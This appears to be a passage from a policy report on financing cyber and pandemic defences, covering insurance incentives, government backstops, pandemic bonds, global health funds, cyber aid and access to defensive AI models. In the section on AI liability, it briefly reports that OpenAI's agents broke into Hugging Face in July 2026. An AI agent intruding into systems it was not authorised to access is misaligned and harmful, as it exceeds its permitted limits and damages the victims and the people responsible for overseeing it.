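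Older research found that insurance gave firms only weak incentives to improve their security. In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues examined more than 235 American insurance filings. Some insurers charged flat rates, while others based the price largely on a firm's size and, at most, adjusted it for security. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that insurance had so far done little to improve security.

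After ransomware attacks surged, insurers raised prices and tightened their standards, and by 2022 they were paying out a smaller share of their premiums in claims. The drop is weak evidence of better security, because higher prices would have lowered the share even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. An insurer that pays $60 million in claims on $100 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 60%. If it raises prices by half while its customers and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 40%.

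### A small market with falling prices

Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts global cyber premiums at $16.4 billion in 2026. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), expects them to grow by about 4% in 2027. Its rival Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* predicts faster growth, from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion by 2030, or roughly 13% a year.

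Insurers have the least influence over the firms that most need help, because few of them buy cyber insurance, and those without a policy never have to answer an insurer's questions about their security. Swiss Re estimates that 60% to 70% of large companies have cyber insurance, compared with 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized firms and 5% to 10% of very small ones.

Cyber insurance prices have been falling because insurers are competing for customers. Swiss Re puts the fall at about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. US prices were nearly flat by early 2026, but British companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion were paying 19% less, according to Dyson. In October, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that prices were still falling despite warnings about AI from Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase.

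Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May (Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*). Marsh attributes many of them to AI. This is a small sample, but if the rise continues, insurers will have to charge more or accept losses.

Competition between insurers can weaken security requirements as well as lower prices, because an insurer that insists on an expensive control may lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. Insurers were strictest in 2021, when firms were struggling to find cover. They have less leverage now, while AI is making old flaws easier to exploit.

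### Repairs that no single insurer will buy

An insurer gains from hardening its own customers, but a repair to shared software helps its rivals' customers just as much. Suppose that spending $10 million on a widely used library would prevent $100 million in insured losses. An insurer with 5% of the market would avoid $5 million in claims, so paying for the work alone would leave it $5 million worse off. A group of insurers would gain from paying only if it held more than 10% of the market, by Mancur Olson's test for large beneficiaries.

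Even a pool of all insurers would turn down many worthwhile repairs, because most losses are uninsured. Marsh told the Treasury that insurance covers only 1% of the economic losses from cyber incidents. If so, a $10 million repair that saved society $500 million would save insurers $5 million, and they wouldn't pay for it. Marsh earns money by selling insurance, so it has an interest in overstating the uninsured share. But even if insurance covered 5% of losses, the repair would save insurers only $25 million, and a pool would need 40% of the market to recover the $10 million.

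Competition would also make it hard for a pool of insurers to keep its savings. Once claims fell, insurers outside the pool could cut their prices without having paid for the repair, and the members would have to match them. The outside insurers would be free-riding in the same way that software companies do.

Insurers do not seem to have formed a pool to pay for repairs to shared software. The closest is probably CyberAcuView, which seven large insurers, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded in 2021 to combine their data on attacks and work on common standards. Better data could show which software libraries cause the most claims, but somebody else would still have to pay for the repairs. Reinsurers are plausible members of a pool because a few of them take on part of the risk from many insurers, so each has a wider stake in shared software than most insurers do.

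Fire insurers solved a similar problem in the 1890s, when bad wiring for the new electric lighting was burning down buildings. William Merrill, an electrical inspector who worked on the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, persuaded insurers to support a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. One laboratory could test a fuse for the whole industry, and insurers could then favour buildings that used approved products. Manufacturers paid for the tests because approval helped them sell, and their fees eventually replaced the insurers' money.

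Fire insurers only had to get the laboratory started, because it could then charge manufacturers for certification. A software library maintained by a volunteer has no manufacturer to charge, but the companies that build it into their products could pay, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may encourage them to. A certificate for the library would go out of date sooner than one for a fuse, because the code keeps changing after the test.

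A government could instead make every insurer contribute. From 1866, London's fire insurers had to pay £35 to the city's new public fire brigade for every £1 million of property they insured. A levy of 0.1% on global cyber premiums would raise $16.4 million a year, more than the $12.5 million that AI and cloud companies pooled for open-source security in March 2026. Insurers would pass much of the cost on to their customers, and uninsured firms would still benefit for free.

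### When everyone claims at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It can expect about 100 claims, and almost always between 70 and 130, so $130 million will usually cover them.

Now suppose the 1% is the chance that attackers exploit one flaw in software that all 10,000 customers use. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but in most years there are no claims and in the worst year there are $10 billion. The insurer needs access to $10 billion to pay those claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that much at risk, the insurer has to collect $500 million on top of the $100 million in expected claims, which makes the same average risk about six times as expensive to insure.

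In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated the insured losses at up to $1.5 billion, roughly a tenth of a year's cyber insurance premiums. That was an accident with a known fix, but for one severe cyber event, Leader's Edge's *Backstopping Losses* cites estimates of $2.8 billion to $1 trillion. The top figure equals about 61 years of current premiums, though the wide range mostly shows that these estimates are very uncertain.

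Insurers protect themselves by capping what each policy pays. Swiss Re estimates the average limit for a large American company at $120 million. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical billing firm, cost its parent UnitedHealth at least $872 million, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance* (2024). The firm had no cyber insurance and had failed to require extra login checks on a remote-access portal. A policy with an average limit would have covered less than 14% of the loss, but an insurer that required those checks might have prevented all of it.

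Insurers also exclude some causes of loss. In 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who argued that a war exclusion applied. An American appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies. Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as power or internet service. Exclusions keep insurers solvent, but they also remove insurers' reason to help prevent those losses.

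Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put money into a separate account and earn high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Insurers and reinsurers issued the first four publicly marketed cyber bonds in late 2023, worth about $415 million in total, or 4% of the loss in the example. Federal Insurance Office (2024) summarised a conference at which experts welcomed these bonds but recognised that most catastrophic cyber risk remained uncovered.

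### Who covers losses from AI

Most cyber insurers still cover firms that fall victim to an AI-enabled attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a December analysis by the law firm Stewarts, finds that exclusions that would have restricted cover in such a case are not yet common. Brokers and customers would oppose them, since a cyber policy that excluded AI would soon be worth very little.

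Insurers are moving faster to exclude harm that a customer's own AI causes. Three standard exclusions are now available for general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury and property damage. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for such policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't show that it has. The lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but saw reasons for insurers to hold back, including the risk of losing customers (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)).

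Most policies don't mention AI. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers found most of the market had taken no position on it. An insurer that has taken no position may be carrying a risk it never priced, and it has no reason to ask how the customer controls its AI.

AI developers need more cover than insurers are willing to sell. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, while insurers who specialise in AI estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens of billions of dollars or more (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Insurers could still require safety tests as a condition of a small policy, but an insurer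 that would pay at most $50 million has little reason to worry about a $10 billion accident.

### Calls for a government backstop

A backstop is a government's promise to pay part of the losses above some level. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports Swiss Re's view that extreme cyber losses exceed what private companies can cover. Reinsurers would benefit from a backstop, but their view is supported by the fact that cyber losses are correlated, so many policyholders can have large losses at the same time.

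The US already has a government backstop for insurers' terrorism losses. It applies once the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

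Many serious cyberattacks wouldn't qualify for coverage under the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) points out that an attack has to be violent or coercive, and the government may take months to work out who was responsible. GAO recommended that the Treasury and CISA jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks justify a federal insurance programme. The Treasury decided in March 2024 to explore what form one could take, but by April 2026 it had not told GAO when it would finish.

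Supporters disagree about what a new programme should cover. The think tank FDD (2026) wants a separate federal reinsurance programme for risks that cyber policies already cover, so that insurers can offer higher limits. BENS's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024), from a group of business executives, proposes a pool for attacks that private insurers deliberately leave out through war exclusions. The association of state insurance regulators told the Treasury that cyber insurance wasn't suffering the kind of shortage that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Falling prices support that view for everyday attacks, but they are weak evidence about losses that policies exclude.

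The terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027, which may give Congress a chance to act. However, the House bill to extend it for seven years would leave it largely unchanged, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

Britain has in effect already provided a backstop without charging for it. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month and left many small suppliers without a buyer. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan. Ciaran Martin, who chairs a technical committee at the Cyber Monitoring Centre, later questioned whether it should have done so (CSO Online, *Are nations ready to be the cybersecurity insurers of last resort?*, 2026). The guarantee protected workers who had no say in the company's security, but it may encourage other large companies to expect a rescue.

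Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurance pool that the Treasury guarantees, is the obvious model for a formal British scheme. In October 2025 the minister Lucy Rigby said the government had no plans to extend it to further cyber risks (Rigby, 2025, *Pool Re*). A month later, a committee of MPs urged the government to expand schemes of this kind (Wells, 2025, *MPs urge expansion of government reinsurance schemes as cyber threats rise*). In February 2026 the government fully accepted only four of the committee's 25 recommendations on economic security, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026). Biba, which represents insurance brokers, has also proposed a cyber backstop, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that Pool Re has done preparatory work on one.

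A badly designed backstop would add to moral hazard, so GAO recommends that any American programme include specific security requirements and dedicated funding from everyone who takes part. A government that covered every insurer's worst losses would also have a reason to pay for shared repairs, because it would save money on each catastrophe it prevented. It wouldn't face the dilemma of the insurer with 5% of the market. Pool Re already offers free security advice and a tool for assessing vulnerabilities, according to Clementi (2024). A cyber pool could also spend part of its income on repairing the software that its members' customers share.

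### Why pandemics are harder

An insurer can ask a restaurant to fit sprinklers, but nothing the restaurant does will noticeably change the chance of a pandemic. Premium discounts therefore can't do much to prevent one. Pandemic losses are also harder to spread than fire losses, because a pandemic can close businesses in every country at once and reduce the value of the investments that insurers rely on to pay claims.

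In 2020, many firms had business-interruption insurance, which replaces income when a business has to close. Whether it covered COVID-19 depended on the policy's wording. Britain's financial regulator took eight insurers to court over a sample of policies, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court largely sided with policyholders. The case potentially affected about 370,000 of them. American courts mostly sided with insurers, because the typical policy required physical damage to property and many policies had excluded viruses since 2006.

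American insurers said they could not have paid anyway. Their trade association estimated in 2020 that small businesses alone were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month. The industry had about $800 billion in spare capital for claims of every kind, enough to cover two or three months of those losses. The association had reason to choose high estimates because it was arguing against bills that would have forced insurers to pay, but losses half as large would still have used up that capital within months.

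In 2017 the World Bank tried to move some pandemic risk to investors. It sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through related contracts, to help the world's poorest countries during an outbreak. Germany and Japan paid most of the cost. Buyers of the riskier bond earned 11.1 percentage points above a standard interest rate, and buyers of the safer one earned 6.5 points above it. In return, they would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met set conditions for deaths, spread and growth.

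An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country. A separate World Bank cash fund provided help. For COVID-19, the rules required at least 12 weeks of data and evidence that cases in eligible countries were still growing. The bonds and related contracts were not triggered until April 2020, after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. They released about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

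Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had criticised the design for waiting until an outbreak was already large. If cases double every week, an outbreak grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks. The economist Lawrence Summers called the scheme "financial goofiness". But the bonds paid out more than donors had spent on them. Investors also need strict, measurable conditions before they risk their money. An earlier trigger would have paid out more often, so investors would have demanded even higher interest. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

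Bonds like these can pay for a response to outbreaks, but their investors cannot prevent them. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, instead gives poorer countries grants to prepare for them.

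## Paying for defences in poorer countries

A rich country has a selfish reason to pay for disease control in a poorer one, because an undetected outbreak can reach it by plane. In May 2026 health officials announced that Bundibugyo, a rare species of Ebola virus, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and had reached Uganda. Within days an American working there for a nonprofit was ill. The US government arranged to move that person and six others who might have caught the virus to Germany, according to WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026). CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September, almost all of them far from any donor country.

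Ebola is unlikely to become a pandemic because it spreads through body fluids. A virus that spreads through the air is much more dangerous to everyone. The head of the World Health Organization links COVID-19 to more than 20 million excess deaths and over $10 trillion in economic losses (Gulf News, *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*).

Rich countries have less self-interested reason to fund poorer countries' defences against most cyberattacks than against disease outbreaks. One infected traveller can start an outbreak in a new city, but hackers rarely need a weak network in a poor country to attack a rich one. If they lose a hijacked server in Nairobi, they can rent one in Frankfurt. Exceptions include NotPetya, which spread worldwide from Ukraine. A donor that cared only about its own safety would therefore help a few countries whose networks are closely tied to its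 own, and would have little reason to protect a small country's tax office.

### Self-interest and fairness

Self-interest also justifies less spending than the world needs. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world an average of more than $700 billion a year (CEPI, 2026). Its plan for 2027 to 2031 costs $3.6 billion, or $720 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it cut those losses by about 0.1%.

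If Britain would bear 3% of pandemic losses, a dollar it gives to CEPI has to save $33 worldwide to save Britain $1. If Britain counted only its own losses, the plan would have to cut pandemic losses by about 3.4% to be worth supporting. The United States has roughly a quarter of the world economy, so each dollar it gives needs to save only about $4 worldwide. The United States is the large beneficiary in Mancur Olson's theory, which helps explain why international health funds have relied on it so much.

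The fairness argument is that rich countries should pay more because they can afford to, and because a child's protection from disease shouldn't depend on where the child was born. This applies whether or not the donor gains. Ministers often combine the fairness argument with one based on self-interest. Chris Elmore, a British foreign office minister, called pandemic prevention "both a global responsibility and in the UK's national interest".

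But the two arguments lead to different spending. A self-interested donor would pay a Congolese laboratory to identify new viruses, but would have less reason to treat the patients once it was sure the outbreak was contained. It would have almost no reason to fight malaria, which seldom spreads in cool countries but kills hundreds of thousands of people a year elsewhere.

### Four ways to split the bill

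Suppose three countries, one rich, one middle-income and one poor, want a shared outbreak-detection network that costs $100 million a year. It would save the rich country $600 million a year, the middle-income country $300 million and the poor country $100 million. Of every ten outbreaks, one starts in the rich country, four in the middle-income country and five in the poor country.

| | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
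|---|---|---|---|
| Size of economy | $20 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| Bill by income | $80 million | $19.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Bill by benefit | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Bill by contribution to the risk | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| Voluntary pledges | $45 million | $10 million | $1 million |

All three countries would gain under any of the first three rules, but they could argue about which one to use for so long that nobody builds the network. Voluntary pledges would avoid this argument but leave the network $44 million short.

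Income is the easiest basis for dividing the cost because it is the easiest to measure. Benefit is harder to measure, and each country has a reason to understate its own. Measuring benefit in money also gives more weight to losses in rich countries, where a lost day of work costs more.

Charging countries by their contribution to the risk resembles making polluters pay. Here it would cost the poor country 0.025% of its income, a rate 500 times the rich country's, and would give it a reason to hide outbreaks. The bills also depend on what counts as a contribution. If the main danger were viruses engineered with the help of AI, the countries where companies develop the models could have to pay most of the bill.

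Governments have not agreed on one principle for who should pay. A draft declaration for a UN meeting in September 2026 recognised both states' primary responsibility for their own people's health and "the need to prioritize equity" (United Nations (2026)). In practice, WHO charges its members dues based mainly on income, while the Pandemic Fund and CEPI depend on voluntary pledges.

### The Pandemic Fund

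The Pandemic Fund's grants pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Donor and recipient countries have equal representation on its board. By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion, and the fund had awarded $1.4 billion to 67 projects covering 128 countries, according to Pandemic Fund (2026). The awards average about $11 million per country.

Much less money had reached the projects when the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) counted it on 30 June 2025.

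| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged | $2,672 million |
| Covered by signed agreements | $2,255 million |
| Received from donors | $1,732 million |
| Approved for projects | $826 million |
| Transferred for projects | $225 million |

Only about 8% of the pledged money had gone out to projects. The fund had earned $169 million from investing the money it held, three-quarters as much as it had transferred. Some delay is normal, because projects last for years and the fund pays in instalments. But $975 million was still unassigned, although countries have asked for more than six times what the fund can give. The third round of grants, announced in February 2026, has since used part of that money.

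The list of donors shows how uneven voluntary pledges can be. The US had paid $700 million, or 40% of the money received. Italy had pledged €150 million, while Britain, with a larger economy, had pledged £25 million and paid £10 million. Indonesia had pledged $50 million, the same as China.

The US had also pledged another $417 million, the only pledge on the list without a signed agreement to pay it. This seems to be the rest of the contribution announced in the US Department of the Treasury's *United States Announces Up to $667 Million Planned Contribution* (2024). At a pledging event later in 2024, the fund had raised $982 million towards a $2 billion target, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. If that total included the planned US contribution, the other donors had offered about $315 million between them. CSIS's *Priya Basu, the Pandemic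 Fund* (2026) reports that the fund still has the Trump administration's support but describes its finances as "fragile and voluntary".

The Pandemic Fund says its first two funding rounds strengthened more than 12,000 health facilities and trained over 140,000 people. The 7-1-7 standard gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven more to begin an effective response. The fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) states that 52% of 31 tracked outbreaks met all three targets, up from 14% in the previous progress report. The sample is small, however, and the fund's own projects supplied the data.

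The fund also describes its portfolio as worth $11.5 billion, which includes $1.4 billion of its own grants, $4 billion from recipient governments and $6.1 billion from other international funders. Some of these governments and funders may have contributed because of the grants, but others would have spent the money anyway, so it would be wrong to credit the fund with the whole amount.

### CEPI and the missing Ebola vaccine

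Surveillance depends heavily on the least prepared countries, but one successful vaccine can protect everybody. CEPI is meant to pay for vaccines that companies have no commercial reason to develop. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus in 2007, but there was still no approved vaccine when it returned in 2026. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, blame a failure to invest rather than a lack of scientific knowledge. They are probably right about the main cause, since the virus had caused only a few outbreaks, all in countries that could not have paid much for a vaccine.

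CEPI is now backing five candidate vaccines against Bundibugyo. It moved within days of the international emergency declaration, and it attributes that speed to earlier spending on adaptable vaccine technology and research networks. The speed is valuable, but people were already dying while the candidates were being tested.

CEPI's next five-year plan would prepare for whole families of viruses, so that developers could adapt earlier work to a new virus in the same family. This makes more sense than trying to finish a vaccine for every rare virus. CEPI had secured $1.1 billion of the plan's $3.6 billion cost when it launched the plan in February (Ehigiator, 2026, *CEPI Unveils Five-Year Strategy to Strengthen Global Pandemic Preparedness*).

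In September CEPI announced $240 million in pledges from Ethiopia, Norway and Britain. Norway pledged $106 million and Britain up to $134 million, so the total includes nothing from Ethiopia, which promised to continue its support. Even if Britain pays in full, the pledges cover less than a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion. In May the European Commission promised up to €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, so part of it comes before the new plan begins (WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026)).

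Britain is also spending £78 million on responding to the Ebola outbreak, according to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026). That is nearly four times what it will give CEPI per year under the plan, which is at most £20 million on average. International donors seem to follow the same cycle as national legislatures.

### The World Health Organization without the United States

WHO coordinates the international response to outbreaks, but member dues have recently covered less than a fifth of its budget. No member's share of the dues can exceed 22%. The rest of WHO's money comes from voluntary contributions, and donors reserve most of it for causes they choose, such as polio. WHO therefore can't freely move money to disease surveillance when it needs to.

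The US was usually WHO's largest donor, contributing about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023. President Trump ordered US withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later, with about $260 million in dues still unpaid. The other members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, but they also cut WHO's planned core budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. WHO has since lost nearly a quarter of its staff. An income-based rule can therefore fail too, because a country that objects to its dues can leave.

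These losses also affect the Pandemic Fund. By June 2025, its board had assigned WHO $397 million, nearly half of the total project money, so a weaker WHO may find it harder to deliver what the fund has paid for.

When the largest donor cuts its funding, others do not always make up the difference. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, also supports clinics and laboratories that can detect new diseases. It sought $18 billion for its latest three-year round. The US cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, Japan by more than half and Germany by more than a quarter. Of the ten leading donors, only Norway increased its pledge, by about 1% (Human Rights Watch, *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions*, 2026). The final total was $12.64 billion, according to allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64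 Billion*.

The simplest models of free-riding predict the opposite, that some donors will give more when another gives less. Governments may instead be copying one another, or may all have had tight budgets at the same time. Either way, a fund that loses American money should not count on other donors to replace it.

### Did aid cuts delay the detection of Ebola?

The US closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025 after cancelling more than 80% of its programmes, and moved what remained to the State Department. Total American aid to the DRC fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $431 million in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn US Public Health Cuts Are Letting Deadly Ebola Outbreak Spiral*.

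The outbreak's first known patients sought care on 24 April 2026. Congolese officials alerted WHO to unexplained deaths on 5 May, and laboratory tests identified the virus ten days later. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths (Straight Arrow's *How Congo’s latest Ebola outbreak unfolded*). The country had missed the seven-day detection target. The delay may have been much longer than seven days, because the virus could have been spreading before April.

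Part of the delay was unrelated to money, because the usual field tests could not detect this species of Ebola and there was fighting in the area. Samples had to travel more than 600 miles to the capital, Kinshasa, and some arrived late or spoiled. USAID used to help transport samples and train health workers to pack them properly. Ana Budipo-Mbuyamba, who once ran its health office in the DRC, recalled using humanitarian money to charter a plane for samples (WXXI News' *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026)).

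*US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis* (Kent and Hansler, 2026) reports that the International Rescue Committee, an aid group working in the region, blamed health funding cuts for weaker surveillance and shortages of protective equipment. A senior State Department official denied that the cuts had slowed the response and said USAID had no person or programme in the region that would have detected the outbreak.

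Even if the official is right that no USAID employee would have spotted the first cases, the closure could still have slowed the samples. The cuts probably lengthened a delay that would have happened anyway, but nobody has shown by how much. Comparing how long samples took to reach Kinshasa before and after the closure would provide better evidence.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

A country that reports a new virus risks losing flights and trade, and companies may use its samples to develop a vaccine it can't afford. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO in 2007 because of this concern about vaccines. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a system for sharing pandemic flu viruses and the products made from them, but it doesn't cover other diseases.

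The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend the bargain. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produced them, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. The agreement doesn't require any country to spend a set amount on preparedness.

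The bargain isn't in force. Its details will go in an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is ready. In May 2026 the negotiators asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. After further talks in November, they aimed for May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

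The main dispute is over who can use the sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to let people download them anonymously, and that the draft would not have made users sign enforceable contracts. Developing countries fear that they would hand over the data without any guarantee of vaccines in return. In September negotiators were also still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases would take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

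Open access avoids legal delays. Vaccine developers started work within days of scientists publishing the coronavirus sequence in January 2020. But registering takes minutes, and it would leave a record of who had downloaded the sequence of a dangerous virus. Contracts could also exempt researchers and apply only to companies that sell a product. Developing countries have the better argument here, although registration can't stop someone from copying a sequence and passing it on.

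### Cyber aid

In April 2022 the criminal gang Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and disabled its tax and customs systems. The government refused to pay a ransom and declared a national emergency. Another gang then attacked the public health service, and hospital staff had to work on paper. Almost a year after the first attack, the US promised $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's defences.

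Ukraine has received much more. In December 2023 ten countries, including the US, Britain, Germany and Estonia, set up the Tallinn Mechanism to match Ukraine's requests for civilian cyber defence with donors. They raised more than €200 million in the first two years, about 20 times what the Pandemic Fund has awarded per country. The larger sum fits the self-interest argument, because Ukraine and its donors face the same Russian hackers.

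The World Bank has had a trust fund for cybersecurity in poorer countries since 2021, with Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as its first donors. The fund mainly pays for assessments, advice and training. These can help a government plan a larger project, but the government has to borrow or otherwise find the money to carry it out.

In 2020 USAID also began a four-year, $38 million cybersecurity programme to protect critical infrastructure in Ukraine, and later expanded it. The freeze on American aid in early 2025 stopped this kind of work, including training and equipment deliveries, while Ukraine was still under attack.

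All this funding is small compared with the money for biological defence. The nearly $3 billion pledged to the Pandemic Fund is about 120 times what the US promised Costa Rica. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a pandemic can kill millions of people, while a government can usually restore a tax system after a cyberattack. But poorer countries are putting more of their hospitals, payments and power grids online, so neglecting cyber defence is becoming more harmful.

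### Who can get defensive AI models

Access to the best AI models for finding software flaws is another form of aid, and companies decide who gets it. OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment of September 2026 began with the United States, and partner countries were due to follow within weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the money as credit for OpenAI's own products, so a poor country can't use it to hire anyone.

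Later that month, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. By November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also listed NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. The announcement doesn't make clear how much of this access the $1 billion is subsidising.

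Of the four countries, only Ukraine is outside the World Bank's high-income group. Agencies in other countries, such as Kenya or Bolivia, may also have access, since an announcement about NATO would not mention them. But most of the first governments to benefit had experienced security teams and close ties to Washington. NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. Even at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, using that many every month would cost $3.6 million a year, which a small country's cyber agency could hardly afford without a discount.

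Countries without access can still benefit from what others find. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers, which are cheap and popular in many poorer countries. MikroTik released fixes that anyone can install. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four have published fixes.

A country still needs local staff to find the mistakes in a tax system that only it uses and to install updates in its ministries, since no foreign agency can do either. Language can add to the work, because many technical warnings appear only in English, and AI models tend to perform worse in languages with little written material online.

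Dependence is a further risk, because a company or government could suddenly withdraw an AI model. In March 2025 the US government briefly cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images during a political dispute. African health officials already have similar worries about vaccines. Ethiopia's health minister, Mekdes Daba, wants life-saving products "increasingly developed by Africa", not only delivered there. The South African epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim said "We've moved on" when discussing the missing American help with Ebola.

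An agency can avoid being cut off if it downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers. But attackers can download the same model, and the agency still has to buy the hardware and train people to use the model.

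## Whether the money can arrive in time

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By about early September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 has reached Mythos Preview's level in cyberattacks. If he is right, those defenders had a lead of about five months.

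Most small defenders had almost no lead. OpenAI announced its $1 billion in subsidised access on 3 September, and Anthropic launched its free scanner for open-source projects in October, so this help arrived at about the same time as the open model or later.

### How long funding takes to work

The times in this table are rough estimates based on a few cases, not measured averages.

| Funding | From decision to installed defence | What takes the time |
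|---|---|---|
| Credit grant | 1 to 6 months | Checking, patching and installing; scanning can start within days |
| Maintainer contract | 2 to 9 months | Finding someone the project trusts, then reviewing and releasing fixes |
| Federal grant | 2 to 5 years | State plans, project approvals and purchasing |
| Infrastructure replacement | 3 to 10 years | Design, procurement and keeping the service running during the work |
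| Vaccine platform | 5 to 15 years, then about a year for each new vaccine | Research, trials and factories |

Credits are quick to hand out because the developer only has to open an account, but getting fixes installed takes longer. A contract can produce results almost as fast if the money goes to people the project already trusts, as it partly did at Drupal.

The federal cybersecurity grants were much slower, partly because states had to plan before they could buy anything. Funders can pay for the slowest part of vaccine development in advance. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine reached the public 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but researchers had already spent decades studying mRNA.

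These times don't include the months before a funder decides. In mid-2026 Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising its first resilience grants a "few short months" after starting work. That is fast for a foundation, but it could use up most of a five-month lead.

### How long a lead lasts

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of lead an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the time between learning what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when they can do it. Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models and adding safeguards.

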